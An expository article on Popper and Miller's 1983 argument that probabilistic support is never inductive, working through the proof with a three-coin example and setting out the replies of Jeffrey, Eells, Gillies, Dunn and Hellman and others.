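# The Popper–Miller argument that probabilistic support is not inductive

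## Induction, probability and the idea of support

When evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, most people who work with probabilities see this as learning from experience, in which past observations give them some reason to believe a claim about things nobody has observed yet. In 1983 the philosophers Karl Popper and David Miller published a two-page letter in *Nature*, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, arguing that this never happens. They held that a hypothesis gains probability only through the part of it that follows deductively from the evidence, and that the rest of it becomes less probable. They placed their proof in a long line of such proofs, all "dead-born from the Press" since David Hume's in 1739, and added that Popper had been producing them for more than fifty years.

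### Hume's problem and the answer from probability

An inductive inference goes from what people have observed to what they have not, or to a general law. For example, bread of a certain look has always nourished those who ate it, so people infer that the next loaf will too. Hume asked what reasoning could justify that step and found only two kinds to consider. A demonstrative argument cannot justify it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will be poisonous. An argument from experience cannot either, because every such argument assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what needs justifying. Henderson stresses in *The Problem of Induction* that Hume did not deny that people make these inferences, which he attributed to custom.

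One response to the problem of induction uses probability to try to show that the next loaf will very probably nourish, though not that it certainly will. Thomas Bayes worked out the basic method in an essay published posthumously in 1764, and Pierre-Simon Laplace turned it into a rule. Suppose an urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and every proportion is equally likely at the outset. If someone draws N balls, replacing each one, and n of them are white, the probability that the next ball is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). After a hundred draws, all white, the probability is 101/102, or about 0.99. It never reaches 1, however long the run. On this view, evidence cannot prove a law, but it can make the law and the predictions that follow from it more probable.

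Philosophers disagree about how much of Hume's problem this solves. The calculation needs starting probabilities and a model of how the balls are drawn from the urn, and Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for starting probabilities that reason alone could fix. Popper and Miller grant the starting probabilities and the arithmetic, but deny that the resulting rise in probability is at all inductive.

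### Three coins and one toss

A small example can introduce everything the argument uses. A bag holds three coins: one has two tails, one is ordinary, and one has two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it without looking. The hypothesis h is "the two-headed coin was drawn". The evidence e is "the first toss lands heads".

The *prior probability* of h is its probability before the evidence comes in, here p(h) = 1/3. The prior probability of the evidence is p(e) = (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1) = 1/2, because the two-tailed coin cannot land heads, the ordinary one does half the time and the two-headed one always does.

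A *conditional probability*, p(a|b), is the probability of a on the supposition that b is true. It equals p(a and b) divided by p(b). The probability of heads given the ordinary coin, for example, is 1/2. The *posterior probability* of h is its conditional probability given the evidence, p(h|e), and *Bayes's theorem* is the formula for working it out:

p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e)

With the coins this gives 1 × 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. Counting faces gives the same result, because the six faces in the bag are equally likely to land upwards, three of them are heads, and two of those three belong to the two-headed coin. A *Bayesian* here is someone who treats degrees of belief as probabilities and moves from the prior to the posterior after learning e.

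One statement *entails* another when the second is true in every possible case in which the first is true. Here h entails e, since a two-headed coin can only land heads, but e does not entail h, since the ordinary coin could also have landed heads. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), which uses much the same example, points out that entailment is set containment, so the set of cases in which h is true lies inside the set in which e is true. A statement therefore cannot be more probable than anything it entails.

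A *logical truth*, such as "the first toss lands heads or it does not", holds in every possible case. Its probability is always 1, so evidence cannot change it. The *content* of a statement is the set of its logical consequences, excluding logical truths. The content of h includes "the first toss lands heads", "the second toss lands heads" and "the coin in play has no tail on it". Adding content to a statement can lower its probability but never raise it, because each added claim is another way the statement could be false.

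Read as a *material conditional*, "if e then h" is false only when e is true and h is false, which makes it the same statement as "h or not e". So "if the first toss lands heads, then the two-headed coin was drawn" is false when the ordinary coin comes up heads and true in every other case. It is true whenever the toss lands tails, even if the two-tailed coin was drawn. Few people use "if" this way in conversation, but logicians do.

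### Support

The quantity in dispute is the difference the evidence makes. The *support* that e gives to h is the posterior minus the prior:

s(h|e) = p(h|e) − p(h)

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, gives this difference as the Bayesian measure of how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. A negative value is *countersupport*, meaning that the evidence lowers the probability of the hypothesis, and zero means that the evidence is neutral. When the toss lands heads, the support for the two-headed coin is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. The probability of the ordinary coin stays at 1/3, so its support is zero. The probability of the two-tailed coin falls from 1/3 to 0, so its support is −1/3.

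The gain for h is an instance of a general rule. When h entails e, p(e|h) is 1, and Bayes's theorem shrinks to p(h|e) = p(h)/p(e). Dividing by a number smaller than 1 makes the result larger, so the posterior exceeds the prior whenever e was uncertain beforehand and h had some probability to begin with. Subtracting the prior gives the size of the gain:

s(h|e) = p(h) × (1 − p(e)) / p(e)

The less expected the evidence, the bigger the gain. If the evidence were ten heads in a row, its prior probability would be 1025/3072, or about a third, and the two-headed coin would rise from 1/3 to 1024/1025. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, describe this calculation as a common and seemingly compelling case for probabilistic induction. A law entails its instances, the instances keep turning up, and the law becomes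 more probable each time. (The division by p(e) is the same for every hypothesis that entails e, which Popper regarded as a serious trouble in its own right.)

### Popper, Miller and the exchange in print

Popper (1902–1994) was born in Vienna and taught at the London School of Economics from 1946. He is best known for the view that scientific theories must be falsifiable, meaning open to refutation by observation. Miller (1942–2024) went to the School to study logic and scientific method, became one of Popper's research assistants and later taught at the University of Warwick. In 1974 he helped to show that Popper's definition of closeness to the truth fails for false theories, but he continued to share Popper's rejection of induction. Parusniková and Taliga (2025), in their obituary *David Miller (1942–2024)*, recall that other students of Popper tried to moderate his anti-inductivism,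 while Miller embraced it and took it further.

Popper's hostility to induction began when he accepted Hume's criticism of it. He recast the problem as a regress, in which anyone who justifies a principle of induction by experience needs a second inductive principle to do so, and a third to justify the second. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, compares him with Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach, who also accepted Hume's criticism but kept induction. Popper concluded that science must do without it. In his account, scientists guess at theories, deduce predictions from them and discard the theories whose predictions fail. This requires only deductive inference, since a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". Norton thinks the proposal is too bold, because successful sciences constantly use inductive inference.

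Popper had a separate reason for distrusting probability as a measure of a theory's worth. Scientists want theories with a lot of content because they can test those severely, but Popper held that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. On that view, someone who wants high probability above all should prefer theories with almost no content. The 1983 argument does not depend on this reasoning. Its mathematics is ordinary probability theory, which Bayesians also accept, and this is a large part of why they felt obliged to answer it.

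Popper and Miller's letter appeared in *Nature* in 1983. In August 1984 the journal printed replies from the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi and the statistician I. J. Good, and a rejoinder from Popper and Miller. Eells describes Jeffrey and Good as critics and Levi as trying to improve the argument. In 1985 Michael Redhead published a new objection in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, and J. Wise and P. T. Landsberg resumed the debate in *Nature*, where Popper and Miller answered them. In 1986 Donald Gillies defended the argument against Redhead, and Levi discussed it again at greater length. On 30 April 1987 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* published Popper and Miller's full statement, the 23-page "Why probabilistic support is not inductive". Eells criticised the argument in 1988, and Mura, in *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive* (1989),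 proposed a way to measure the inductive component that Popper and Miller had said was never positive.

### What "inductive support" can mean

A good deal of this exchange turned on the word "inductive", which the participants used in at least three ways.

In the weakest sense, support is inductive whenever evidence raises the probability of something it does not entail. Eells comes close to this sense when he describes induction as the proper way to change one's degrees of belief in response to evidence. Nobody disputes that inductive support in this sense exists. The head on the first toss raises the probability of h from 1/3 to 2/3 without entailing h. It also raises the probability that the second toss, which nobody has seen yet, will land heads from 1/2 to 5/6.

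In a stricter use, support is inductive only if the evidence raises the probability of what the hypothesis says *beyond* the evidence. Support can fail this test even when the evidence does not entail the hypothesis. Take the hypothesis "the first toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna", and suppose that the chance of rain there is 1/5 whatever the coin does. When the toss lands heads, the probability of the hypothesis doubles from 1/10 to 1/5, but only because its first half has come true. The probability of rain is still 1/5. In 1983 Popper and Miller claimed that all probabilistic support is fundamentally like this, including in the case of the two-headed coin. To defend the claim they had to say what a hypothesis asserts beyond the evidence, and they chose the material conditional "if e then h". In the coin case, many people would instead choose the result of the second toss, whose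 probability did go up.

The most demanding use restricts purely inductive support to pairs of statements that share no content. In their 1987 paper, quoted in Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, Popper and Miller call support "deductively contaminated" unless the hypothesis h and the evidence e are *deductively independent*, meaning that the only consequences they share are logical truths. Their reasoning is that if e and h share any other consequence, e establishes it by deduction, and some of the support for h may come from that deduction.

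Requiring that two statements have no common content excludes nearly every pair. "It is raining in Vienna" and "the first toss lands heads" seem unrelated, yet both entail "it is raining in Vienna or the first toss lands heads", which is not a logical truth. Any two statements a and b share the consequence "a or b", so they can have no common content only if "a or b" is a logical truth, in which case a and b cannot both be false. Miller (2018), in *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)*, notes that such statements are traditionally called subcontraries. Given that every face in the bag is a head or a tail, "the coin in play has a head on it" and "the coin in play has a tail on it" are subcontraries. Learning that the coin has a head lowers the probability that it has a tail from 2/3 to 1/2. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support*, a later reply, argues from the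 same logical fact that it is untenable to look for induction only where deductive relations are absent. The objection has force because Hume's own example fails the test. "Every loaf so far has nourished" and "the next loaf will nourish" share the consequence that at least one of them is true.

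## The theorem and the argument built on it

Almost every hypothesis h shares some content with the evidence e for it, so when e raises the probability of h, the shared content might account for the whole rise. In their 1983 letter, Popper and Miller test this by splitting h into two statements and calculating how much e supports each. The first, here called the *entailed part* of h, is "h or e" (h ∨ e), which follows from e. The second, here called the *conditional part*, is "h or not e" (h ∨ ¬e), the material conditional "if e then h". The mathematics is short and nobody disputes it, but people disagree about the step from it to a conclusion about induction.

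### Splitting a hypothesis in two

Two statements can be true or false together in four ways:

| e | h | h ∨ e | h ∨ ¬e | (h ∨ e) ∧ (h ∨ ¬e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

The last column matches the column for h in every row, so asserting h amounts to asserting both parts. Each part excludes one of the two rows in which h is false. The entailed part excludes the row in which e is also false, and the conditional part excludes the row in which e is true.

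In the coin example, the two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the third row never occurs and "h or e" is just e, "the first toss lands heads". The conditional part starts with a probability of 5/6 because it is false for only one of the six faces, the head of the ordinary coin.

### The proof

Assume that p(e) is greater than 0, so that probabilities conditional on e exist. For any two statements a and b,

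p(a) + p(b) = p(a ∧ b) + p(a ∨ b)

because adding p(a) to p(b) counts the cases where both are true twice. Let a be the entailed part and b the conditional part. Their conjunction is h, as the table shows. Their disjunction is a logical truth, since no row makes both of them false, and so it has probability 1. Before the evidence comes in, then,

p(h ∨ e) + p(h ∨ ¬e) = p(h) + 1

The same rule holds for probabilities conditional on e:

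p(h ∨ e|e) + p(h ∨ ¬e|e) = p(h|e) + 1

Subtracting the prior probabilities from the posterior ones cancels the 1s and leaves

s(h ∨ e|e) + s(h ∨ ¬e|e) = s(h|e)

So the support for the two parts adds up to the support for h.

The size of each term takes a few more lines. Since e entails "h or e", p(h ∨ e|e) is 1, and therefore

s(h ∨ e|e) = 1 − p(h ∨ e)

This can never be negative.

For the conditional part, start with the posterior. Once e is true, "h or not e" can only be true through h, so p(h ∨ ¬e|e) = p(h|e). Before the evidence, the conditional part is false only if e is true and h is false, which has probability p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). Its prior is therefore 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)), and its support is

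s(h ∨ ¬e|e) = p(h|e) − 1 + p(e)(1 − p(h|e))

= −(1 − p(h|e)) + p(e)(1 − p(h|e))

= −(1 − p(e))(1 − p(h|e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the minus sign in front means this support is never positive. It is negative whenever p(e) and p(h|e) are both below 1. This completes the proof that evidence never countersupports the entailed part of a hypothesis and never supports the conditional part.

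When the toss lands heads, the entailed part rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. The conditional part falls from 5/6 to 2/3, a loss of 1/6, which agrees with the formula's value of −(1 − 1/2)(1 − 2/3) = −1/6. The two changes sum to 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, the support for the two-headed coin.

Since the two terms add up to s(h|e), the theorem can also be stated without the conditional part, as the claim that e never supports h more than it supports "h or e". In *La probabilitat des de la Logik der Forschung fins al present*, a lecture for the fiftieth anniversary of Popper's first book on scientific method, Miller proves this version from axioms so weak that they do not mention negation. He traces the results to Popper's earlier criticism of Hans Reichenbach for a proposal that treated the conditional probability p(h|e) as the probability of the material conditional "if e then h". The formula above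 gives the exact difference between these two probabilities. In the coin case, the material conditional has a probability of 5/6 and the conditional probability is 2/3, so they differ by 1/6, which is also the size of the countersupport.

Popper and Miller described their result as very unexpected. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* disputes this and derives the result as a special case of a more general one about how deductive relations constrain support.

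### The boundary cases

The bag of coins supplies most of the special cases. Each row below shows what a toss of heads does to a different hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Prior and posterior | Support | Entailed part | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has a head on it | 2/3, 1 | +1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| The coin is two-headed | 1/3, 2/3 | +1/3 | +1/2 | −1/6 |
| The coin is ordinary | 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
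| The coin is two-tailed | 1/3, 0 | −1/3 | +1/6 | −1/2 |

*The evidence entails the hypothesis.* A toss of heads entails that the coin has a head on it. Here "h or e" is just h, and "if e then h" is a logical truth whose probability cannot move. The hypothesis says nothing that the evidence has not already settled, so all its support goes to the entailed part. (The conditional part also gets zero if e makes h certain without entailing it, because the formula depends only on p(h|e) being 1.)

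*The evidence refutes the hypothesis.* A toss of heads rules out the two-tailed coin. Since h now entails "not e", the conditional part reduces to "not e" and falls from 1 − p(e) to 0. But the entailed part, "the coin is two-tailed or the toss lands heads", still rises from 5/6 to 1. Critics of the argument have made use of the seeming oddity that part of a refuted hypothesis gains probability. Intellectual Mathematics, though it rejects the argument as a whole, gives an example in which this gain makes sense. Let h be Euclidean geometry, made up of the parallel postulate and the other axioms, and let e be the statement that the other axioms hold but the parallel postulate fails. Then e refutes h, but "h or e" is equivalent to the other axioms, which e entails along with every theorem that follows from them.

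*The evidence is irrelevant.* If p(h|e) = p(h), the two terms are equal and opposite, each of size (1 − p(e))(1 − p(h)). For the ordinary coin they are +1/3 and −1/3. Another example is rain in Vienna, which has a chance of 1/5 however the coin lands. When the toss lands heads, "it is raining or the toss lands heads" goes from 3/5 to 1, and "if the toss lands heads, it is raining" goes from 3/5 to 1/5. The first part gains 2/5 and the second loses 2/5, while the probability of rain stays the same. If the conditional part is all the content of the rain hypothesis that goes beyond the toss, then the toss counts against all of that content, which is surprising, because the toss gives no information about the weather.

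If the evidence was already certain, so that p(e) = 1, both terms are zero. For example, learning that the toss lands heads or tails changes no probabilities.

The formula for the conditional part does not include the prior probability of h. In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Eells illustrates this with two cases. In both, the evidence has a prior of 0.5 and the hypothesis ends up at 0.6, so the conditional part loses 0.2. In the first case the hypothesis started at 0.5, so the evidence supports it by 0.1. In the second it started at 0.7, so the evidence countersupports it by 0.1. The difference comes entirely from the entailed part, which gains 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

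### Does stronger evidence countersupport more?

Popper and Miller wrote that evidence always strongly countersupports the part of a hypothesis that it does not entail, "the more strongly the more the evidence asserts". Miller measures how much e asserts by 1 − p(e), because a stronger statement is less likely to be true. This quantity is one of the two factors in the formula, so the countersupport grows with how much e asserts if the other factor, 1 − p(h|e), stays the same.

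Keeping p(h|e) fixed is easy if the extra evidence is irrelevant. Suppose someone learns that the toss landed heads and that it is raining in Vienna. The probability of the two-headed coin is still 2/3, but the prior probability of the evidence has dropped from 1/2 to 1/10. The countersupport for the conditional part has therefore grown from 1/6 to (9/10)(1/3) = 3/10, just because the evidence now includes a weather report. (The conditional part is also a different statement now, "if the toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna, then the coin is two-headed".)

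When the extra evidence does bear on the hypothesis, p(h|e) changes too, and the claim can fail. In a run of heads, for example, the countersupport is 1/6 (about 0.167) for one head, about 0.117 for two, and about 0.00065 for ten. A report of ten heads has far more content than a report of one, but it also raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 1024/1025, and the drop in p(e) is too small to offset the resulting fall in 1 − p(h|e).

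The word "strongly" needs a similar qualification. The countersupport cannot exceed 1 − p(h|e), so when the evidence makes a hypothesis nearly certain, the conditional part loses almost no probability. "Always" is also too strong, because the conditional part loses none if e was already certain or makes h certain. These corrections do not affect the argument, which requires only that the support for the conditional part is never positive.

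### The argument in six premises

Popper and Miller called the result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability". The theorem alone mentions neither induction nor what a hypothesis says beyond the evidence, so their conclusion needs further premises. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The support that e gives to h is the difference p(h|e) − p(h).
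2. h is equivalent to the conjunction of its entailed part, h ∨ e, and its conditional part, h ∨ ¬e.
3. The support for h is the sum of the support for these two parts.
4. The support for the entailed part is purely deductive.
5. The conditional part is all of h that goes beyond e.
6. Evidence never supports the conditional part.

Therefore, no probabilistic support is inductive.

Premises 2, 3 and 6 are theorems. A truth table verifies premise 2, and the proof above establishes premises 3 and 6, given the measure of support in premise 1.

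Premise 1 is a choice of measure, and most of the argument would still hold under a different one. Suppose support were measured by the ratio p(h|e)/p(h) instead, so that anything above 1 counts as support. The ratio for the conditional part would be below 1, because its probability still falls, and Miller shows that h would still get no more support than its entailed part. But Premise 3 would fail. In the coin case, the probabilities of h and its entailed part both double, while the probability of the conditional part drops to 4/5 of its former value. The ratios for the two parts, 2 and 4/5, neither add nor multiply to give 2, the ratio for h.

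Premises 4 and 5 are interpretation. They connect the formulas to the words "deductive" and "beyond", and no calculation can establish them.

The conclusion does not need both premises, though. Gillies relies on premise 4 in his 1986 defence, which Intellectual Mathematics quotes. He reasons that "h or e" follows logically from e, so its support must be purely deductive. Any inductive support would then have to lie in the remaining term of the sum, which is never positive. This reasoning does not require the conditional part to contain all of h's content beyond e.

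The argument can also be made from premise 5 without premise 4. If inductive support means support for the content of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and the conditional part is all of that content, then premise 6 directly rules out inductive support. Intellectual Mathematics points out that some critics have missed this version and attacked only the claim about the entailed part. To defeat both versions, a critic has to reject both premise 4 and premise 5, or reject the inference from them to the conclusion.

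### Why call the entailed part's support deductive?

The case for premise 4 starts from the fact that e entails "h or e". Anyone who learns e can infer "h or e" by logic alone, without the assumption that Hume questioned. "h or e" is also the strongest statement that follows from h and e separately. Any other statement that follows from each of them must be true whenever either is true, so "h or e" entails it. The entailed part therefore contains everything that h and e have in common.

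Miller illustrates this with the sunrise. "The sun will rise tomorrow" entails "the sun will rise at least once in the two days beginning today", and today's sunrise has already verified the second statement. In his view, evidence about the past only seems to give information about the future, because ordinary statements about the future share some of their content with statements about the past and present.

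Under Laplace's rule, someone who has never seen a sunrise and treats each day as a draw from Laplace's urn gives a sunrise tomorrow a probability of 1/2. Seeing one today raises that to 2/3, so the support is 1/6. The entailed part, "the sun rises today or tomorrow", goes from 2/3 to 1 and gains 1/3. The conditional part, "if the sun rises today, it will rise tomorrow", goes from 5/6 to 2/3 and loses 1/6. The theorem therefore applies to a simple prediction as well as to a hypothesis that entails its evidence.

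Another of Miller's theorems fits his reading well: learning only "h or e" would raise the probability of h at least as much as learning e does. Someone who learned only that the sun rises on at least one of the two days would give a sunrise tomorrow a probability of 3/4, compared with 2/3 after seeing it rise today. This is because "h or e" eliminates only cases in which h is false, whereas e may also eliminate some in which h is true. So the shared content alone provides at least as much support as e does, and sometimes more. This doesn't settle whether the support is deductive, since "the sun rises at least once in two days" does not entail a sunrise tomorrow either. Eells objects to premise 4 on different grounds, arguing that evidence can support a statement it entails in a way that is not purely deductive.

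Premise 4 also assumes that "h or e" is a genuine part of the content of h. Many philosophers doubt that someone who predicts a sunrise has said anything about "a sunrise tomorrow or a flood in Chicago". Miller (2023), in *Logical Content and Its Malcontents*, replies that such disjunctions look less artificial when rewritten as conditionals. "h or e" is the same statement as "if not e, then h". Someone who asserts h without qualification asserts it for every case, including the one in which e is false. He compares this to the way someone who asserts a general law asserts each of its instances.

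### Why call the conditional part "all that goes beyond"?

Miller's rewriting also makes premise 5 easier to grasp. It expresses the entailed part as "h, if e is false" and the conditional part as "h, if e is true", and h amounts to both claims together. Learning that e is true settles the first claim, which concerns only the case where e is false, and leaves the second open. Once e is known, the second claim is equivalent to h, so every prediction that follows from h also follows from it.

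But h is also equivalent to itself once e is known, so this does not explain why the part that goes beyond e should be the conditional rather than h itself. In their 1983 letter, which Martin and colleagues quote, Popper and Miller answer that each factor is the weakest statement that yields h when combined with the other. In the truth table, getting from "h or e" to h requires excluding just one more row, the one in which e is true and h is false. The conditional excludes only that row. Any other statement that yields h when combined with "h or e" must exclude it too, and so entails the conditional. "The two-headed coin was drawn" would also work, but it repeats the claim that the toss lands heads. Popper and Miller wanted an addition that completes the hypothesis, as they put it in 1987, "without duplicating anything already there".

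Popper and Miller also point out that the conditional part, "h or not e", shares no content with the evidence e. Any statement that follows from each of them must be true whether e is true or false, so it is a logical truth. The two are therefore deductively independent, and no deduction from e can account for any of the support that e gives to the conditional part. They thought that purely inductive support, if it existed, should appear here, but the support e gives to the conditional part is never positive.

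How convincing this is depends on how one divides up a statement's content. One option, which Miller describes but does not adopt, is to identify that content with the set of cases the statement excludes. The hypothesis then splits exactly into its two parts, because it excludes two rows of the table and each part excludes a different one. The amounts of content also add up if one measures them by 1 − p. The two-headed coin hypothesis has a content of 2/3, of which 1/2 belongs to the entailed part and 1/6 to the conditional part.

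If the content of a statement is instead the set of its consequences, as Popper and Miller hold, much of the content of h belongs to neither part. Miller notes that two statements together usually have consequences that neither has alone. "The second toss lands heads" follows from h, but it does not follow from "the first toss lands heads" alone or from "if the first toss lands heads, then the two-headed coin was drawn" alone. So it belongs to neither part, even though it goes beyond the evidence and a head on the first toss makes it more probable.

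## Which part of a hypothesis goes beyond the evidence?

According to premise 5, the conditional part is all of h that goes beyond e. This leaves out "the second toss lands heads", even though a first head raises the probability of that prediction from 1/2 to 5/6. People usually have this sort of prediction in mind when they talk about induction. The philosophers Colin Howson and Allan Franklin wrote in 1994 that the premise had been "almost uniformly rejected" (quoted in Intellectual Mathematics).

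### Jeffrey's objection

Jeffrey raised the objection in his 1984 letter to *Nature*. As Eells notes in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Jeffrey denied that "h or not e" is all of h that goes beyond e, and he discussed other ways of dividing a hypothesis. (Some readers trace the objection to his book *The Logic of Decision*, whose second edition came out in 1983, but Eells cites only the letter.)

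The coin example shows how much premise 5 leaves out. The conditional part is the disjunction "h or not e", and a statement follows from a disjunction only if it follows from each side. So a consequence of h belongs to the conditional part only if it also follows from "not e", which here means that the first toss lands tails. Premise 5 therefore counts a prediction as going beyond the evidence only if a tail on the first toss would have guaranteed it. "The second toss lands heads" does not count, since an ordinary or two-tailed coin can land tails twice.

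There are four possible combinations of coin and first toss: the two-headed coin lands heads (probability 1/3), the ordinary coin lands heads (1/6), the ordinary coin lands tails (1/6), and the two-tailed coin lands tails (1/3). If equivalent statements count once and logical truths don't count, h entails seven statements about the coin and its first toss.

| Consequence of h | Where it belongs | Prior and posterior | Support |
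|---|---|---|---|
| The first toss lands heads | Entailed part | 1/2, 1 | +1/2 |
| The coin has a head on it | Entailed part | 2/3, 1 | +1/3 |
| If the first toss lands tails, the coin is two-tailed | Entailed part | 5/6, 1 | +1/6 |
| The coin is two-headed | Neither | 1/3, 2/3 | +1/3 |
| The face underneath is a head | Neither | 1/2, 2/3 | +1/6 |
| Both faces are the same | Neither | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 |
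| If the first toss lands heads, the coin is two-headed | Conditional part | 5/6, 2/3 | −1/6 |

The evidence entails three of the hypothesis's seven consequences. Of the other four, two become more probable, one stays equally probable, and only the conditional part becomes less probable. "The face underneath is a head" is perhaps the clearest example of what Popper and Miller leave out when they count only the conditional part as going beyond the evidence. Someone who sees a head facing up hasn't seen the other side of the coin, yet the probability that the other side is also a head has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

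Intellectual Mathematics raises the same objection with an example in which h is Euclidean geometry and the entailed part is all the axioms except the parallel postulate. The conditional part is "if the other axioms hold, so does the parallel postulate". Pythagoras's theorem follows from h. It doesn't follow from the other axioms alone, so it seems to go beyond them, but it doesn't follow from the conditional alone either. Because e refutes h here, the example can't show that evidence supports anything unobserved, but it does show that the division can leave one of a theory's best-known results out of both parts.

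### Splitting the prediction again

A defender of the argument can answer Jeffrey by applying the theorem to the prediction. Two tosses of a coin from the bag have four possible outcomes: two heads (5/12), heads then tails (1/12), tails then heads (1/12), and two tails (5/12). The prediction "The second toss lands heads" excludes heads then tails and two tails.

The prediction is that the second toss lands heads. Its entailed part is "at least one of the two tosses lands heads", which is false only if both land tails. A head on the first toss raises the probability of this part from 7/12 to 1, an increase of 5/12. The prediction's conditional part is "if the first toss lands heads, so does the second", which is false only if the first lands heads and the second tails. The same evidence lowers the probability of this part from 11/12 to 5/6, a decrease of 1/12. The sum of the two changes is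 5/12 − 1/12 = 1/3, which is the support for the prediction.

On this view, the prediction is only partly about the unseen toss, because the prediction and the evidence both rule out two tails. The first head establishes this shared claim, and the rest of the prediction becomes less probable. The same reasoning applies to the face underneath the coin and to any other consequence of h that the evidence supports, so a critic can't refute premise 5 just by finding more examples.

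But the reply assumes premise 5 again, now for the prediction instead of h. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey thinks that all of "the second toss lands heads" goes beyond a report of the first toss. According to the reply, only "if the first toss lands heads, so does the second" goes beyond that report, but this just applies the disputed definition to a new statement. The reply shows that Popper and Miller can hold their view consistently, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

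A comparison with an ordinary coin gives a reason to doubt that the conditional part is what the prediction adds to the evidence. Suppose everyone knows that the coin is ordinary, so that the first toss is no guide to the second. When the first toss lands heads, the entailed part of the prediction goes from 3/4 to 1 and the conditional part goes from 3/4 to 1/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so the prediction stays at 1/2. With an unknown coin from the bag they don't cancel, because a head makes it more likely that the coin is the two-headed one. The first head gives the prediction support of 0 with the ordinary coin and 1/3 with the unknown coin, and most people would call that difference learning from experience. Yet the conditional part loses probability in both cases, so anyone who looked only at that part would conclude that the first head counts against what the prediction adds, whether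 or not the first toss is any guide to the second.

### The demand for a better definition

According to *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox*, Popper and Miller responded to Jeffrey by insisting that anyone who disputes their division of a hypothesis should offer another. By 1987 critics had proposed many statements that seem to go beyond the evidence without belonging to the conditional part, including h itself and examples involving ravens and actual science. In a paper that year, quoted by Intellectual Mathematics, Popper and Miller conceded that "the facts are of course as stated" but called the objection "devoid of merit", because none of the examples shows evidence supporting a statement to which it has no deductive connection.

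Two statements that are deductively independent in Popper and Miller's sense can never support each other, so no example of such support is possible. Intellectual Mathematics objects that this is a different claim from the one under attack. The critics were denying that the conditional part is all of h that goes beyond e, not that supported statements share content with the evidence, which follows at once from the theorem. The 1987 reply concedes the critics' facts about the conditional part but doesn't defend the definition.

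Popper and Miller asked critics for a better account of a hypothesis's *excess content*, the part of it that goes beyond the evidence. Miller later wrote that finding one is "a problem for those who believe in induction, not for us". The challenge is reasonable, and inductivists would benefit from answering it. But Popper and Miller claimed to have a proof, and a proof needs true premises even if critics have no better account to offer.

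It is also doubtful that any answer could have satisfied Popper and Miller. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* describes three things someone might want from a division of h into a deductive part and an inductive part. The support for the two parts should add up to the support for h. The deductive part should get at least as much support as h, since it is a consequence of h. And if induction is possible, the inductive part should sometimes get positive support. The first two requirements rule out the third on any measure of support, because subtracting the deductive part's support from that of h never leaves a positive amount. A critic who accepts the first two has therefore already conceded the argument, and asking for an alternative on those terms begs the question.

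### Other ways of dividing the support

Levi's alternative divisions met the first requirement, that the support for the parts should add up to the support for the whole. Jeffrey favoured divisions that do not meet it. For example, the hypothesis "both tosses land heads" has an obvious division into a claim about the first toss and a claim about the second. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the whole hypothesis rises from 5/12 to 5/6, so its support is 5/12. The claim about the first toss gains 1/2 and the claim about the second gains 1/3, for a total of 5/6, which is twice the support for the whole. The extra 5/12 is the support for "at least one of the tosses lands heads", which follows from each claim and is therefore counted twice when their gains are added.

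Popper and Miller's division avoids the double counting by replacing "the second toss lands heads" with "if the first toss lands heads, so does the second". This gives the correct sum, 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, but the conditional is not the natural description of what the hypothesis adds to the evidence. Jeffrey's kind of division keeps the natural description, but then we can't say exactly how much of the total support is inductive.

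Dropping the requirement that the gains in probability add up seems the better choice if the aim is to find out which claims the evidence makes more probable. Howson and Franklin (1985), in *A bayesian analysis of excess content and the localisation of support*, call the broader issue the "localisation" of support. A Bayesian can address it by calculating the prior and posterior probability of each consequence that matters, as in the table of seven consequences above. The gains need not add up, just as the probabilities of overlapping statements need not.

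J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman showed in 1986 that an exact sum doesn't settle the matter in Popper and Miller's favour either. Their paper, "Dualling", uses the mirror image of the original division. Popper and Miller write h as a conjunction of two weaker statements. The mirror image writes it as a disjunction of two stronger ones, "h and e" and "h and not e". These can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to that of h both before and after the evidence, and the support adds up too:

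s(h|e) = s(h ∧ e|e) + s(h ∧ ¬e|e)

The first term equals p(h|e)(1 − p(e)), which is never negative. The second is never positive, because e refutes "h and not e".

If we apply this division to the second toss, the probability of "heads then heads" rises from 5/12 to 5/6 and that of "tails then heads" falls from 1/12 to 0. The gain of 5/12 and the loss of 1/12 are the same as in the Popperian split. But this time deduction accounts for the loss, since a head on the first toss rules out "tails then heads", and the evidence doesn't entail "heads then heads", the statement that gains probability. Dunn and Hellman used reasoning parallel to Popper and Miller's to reach a contrary conclusion.

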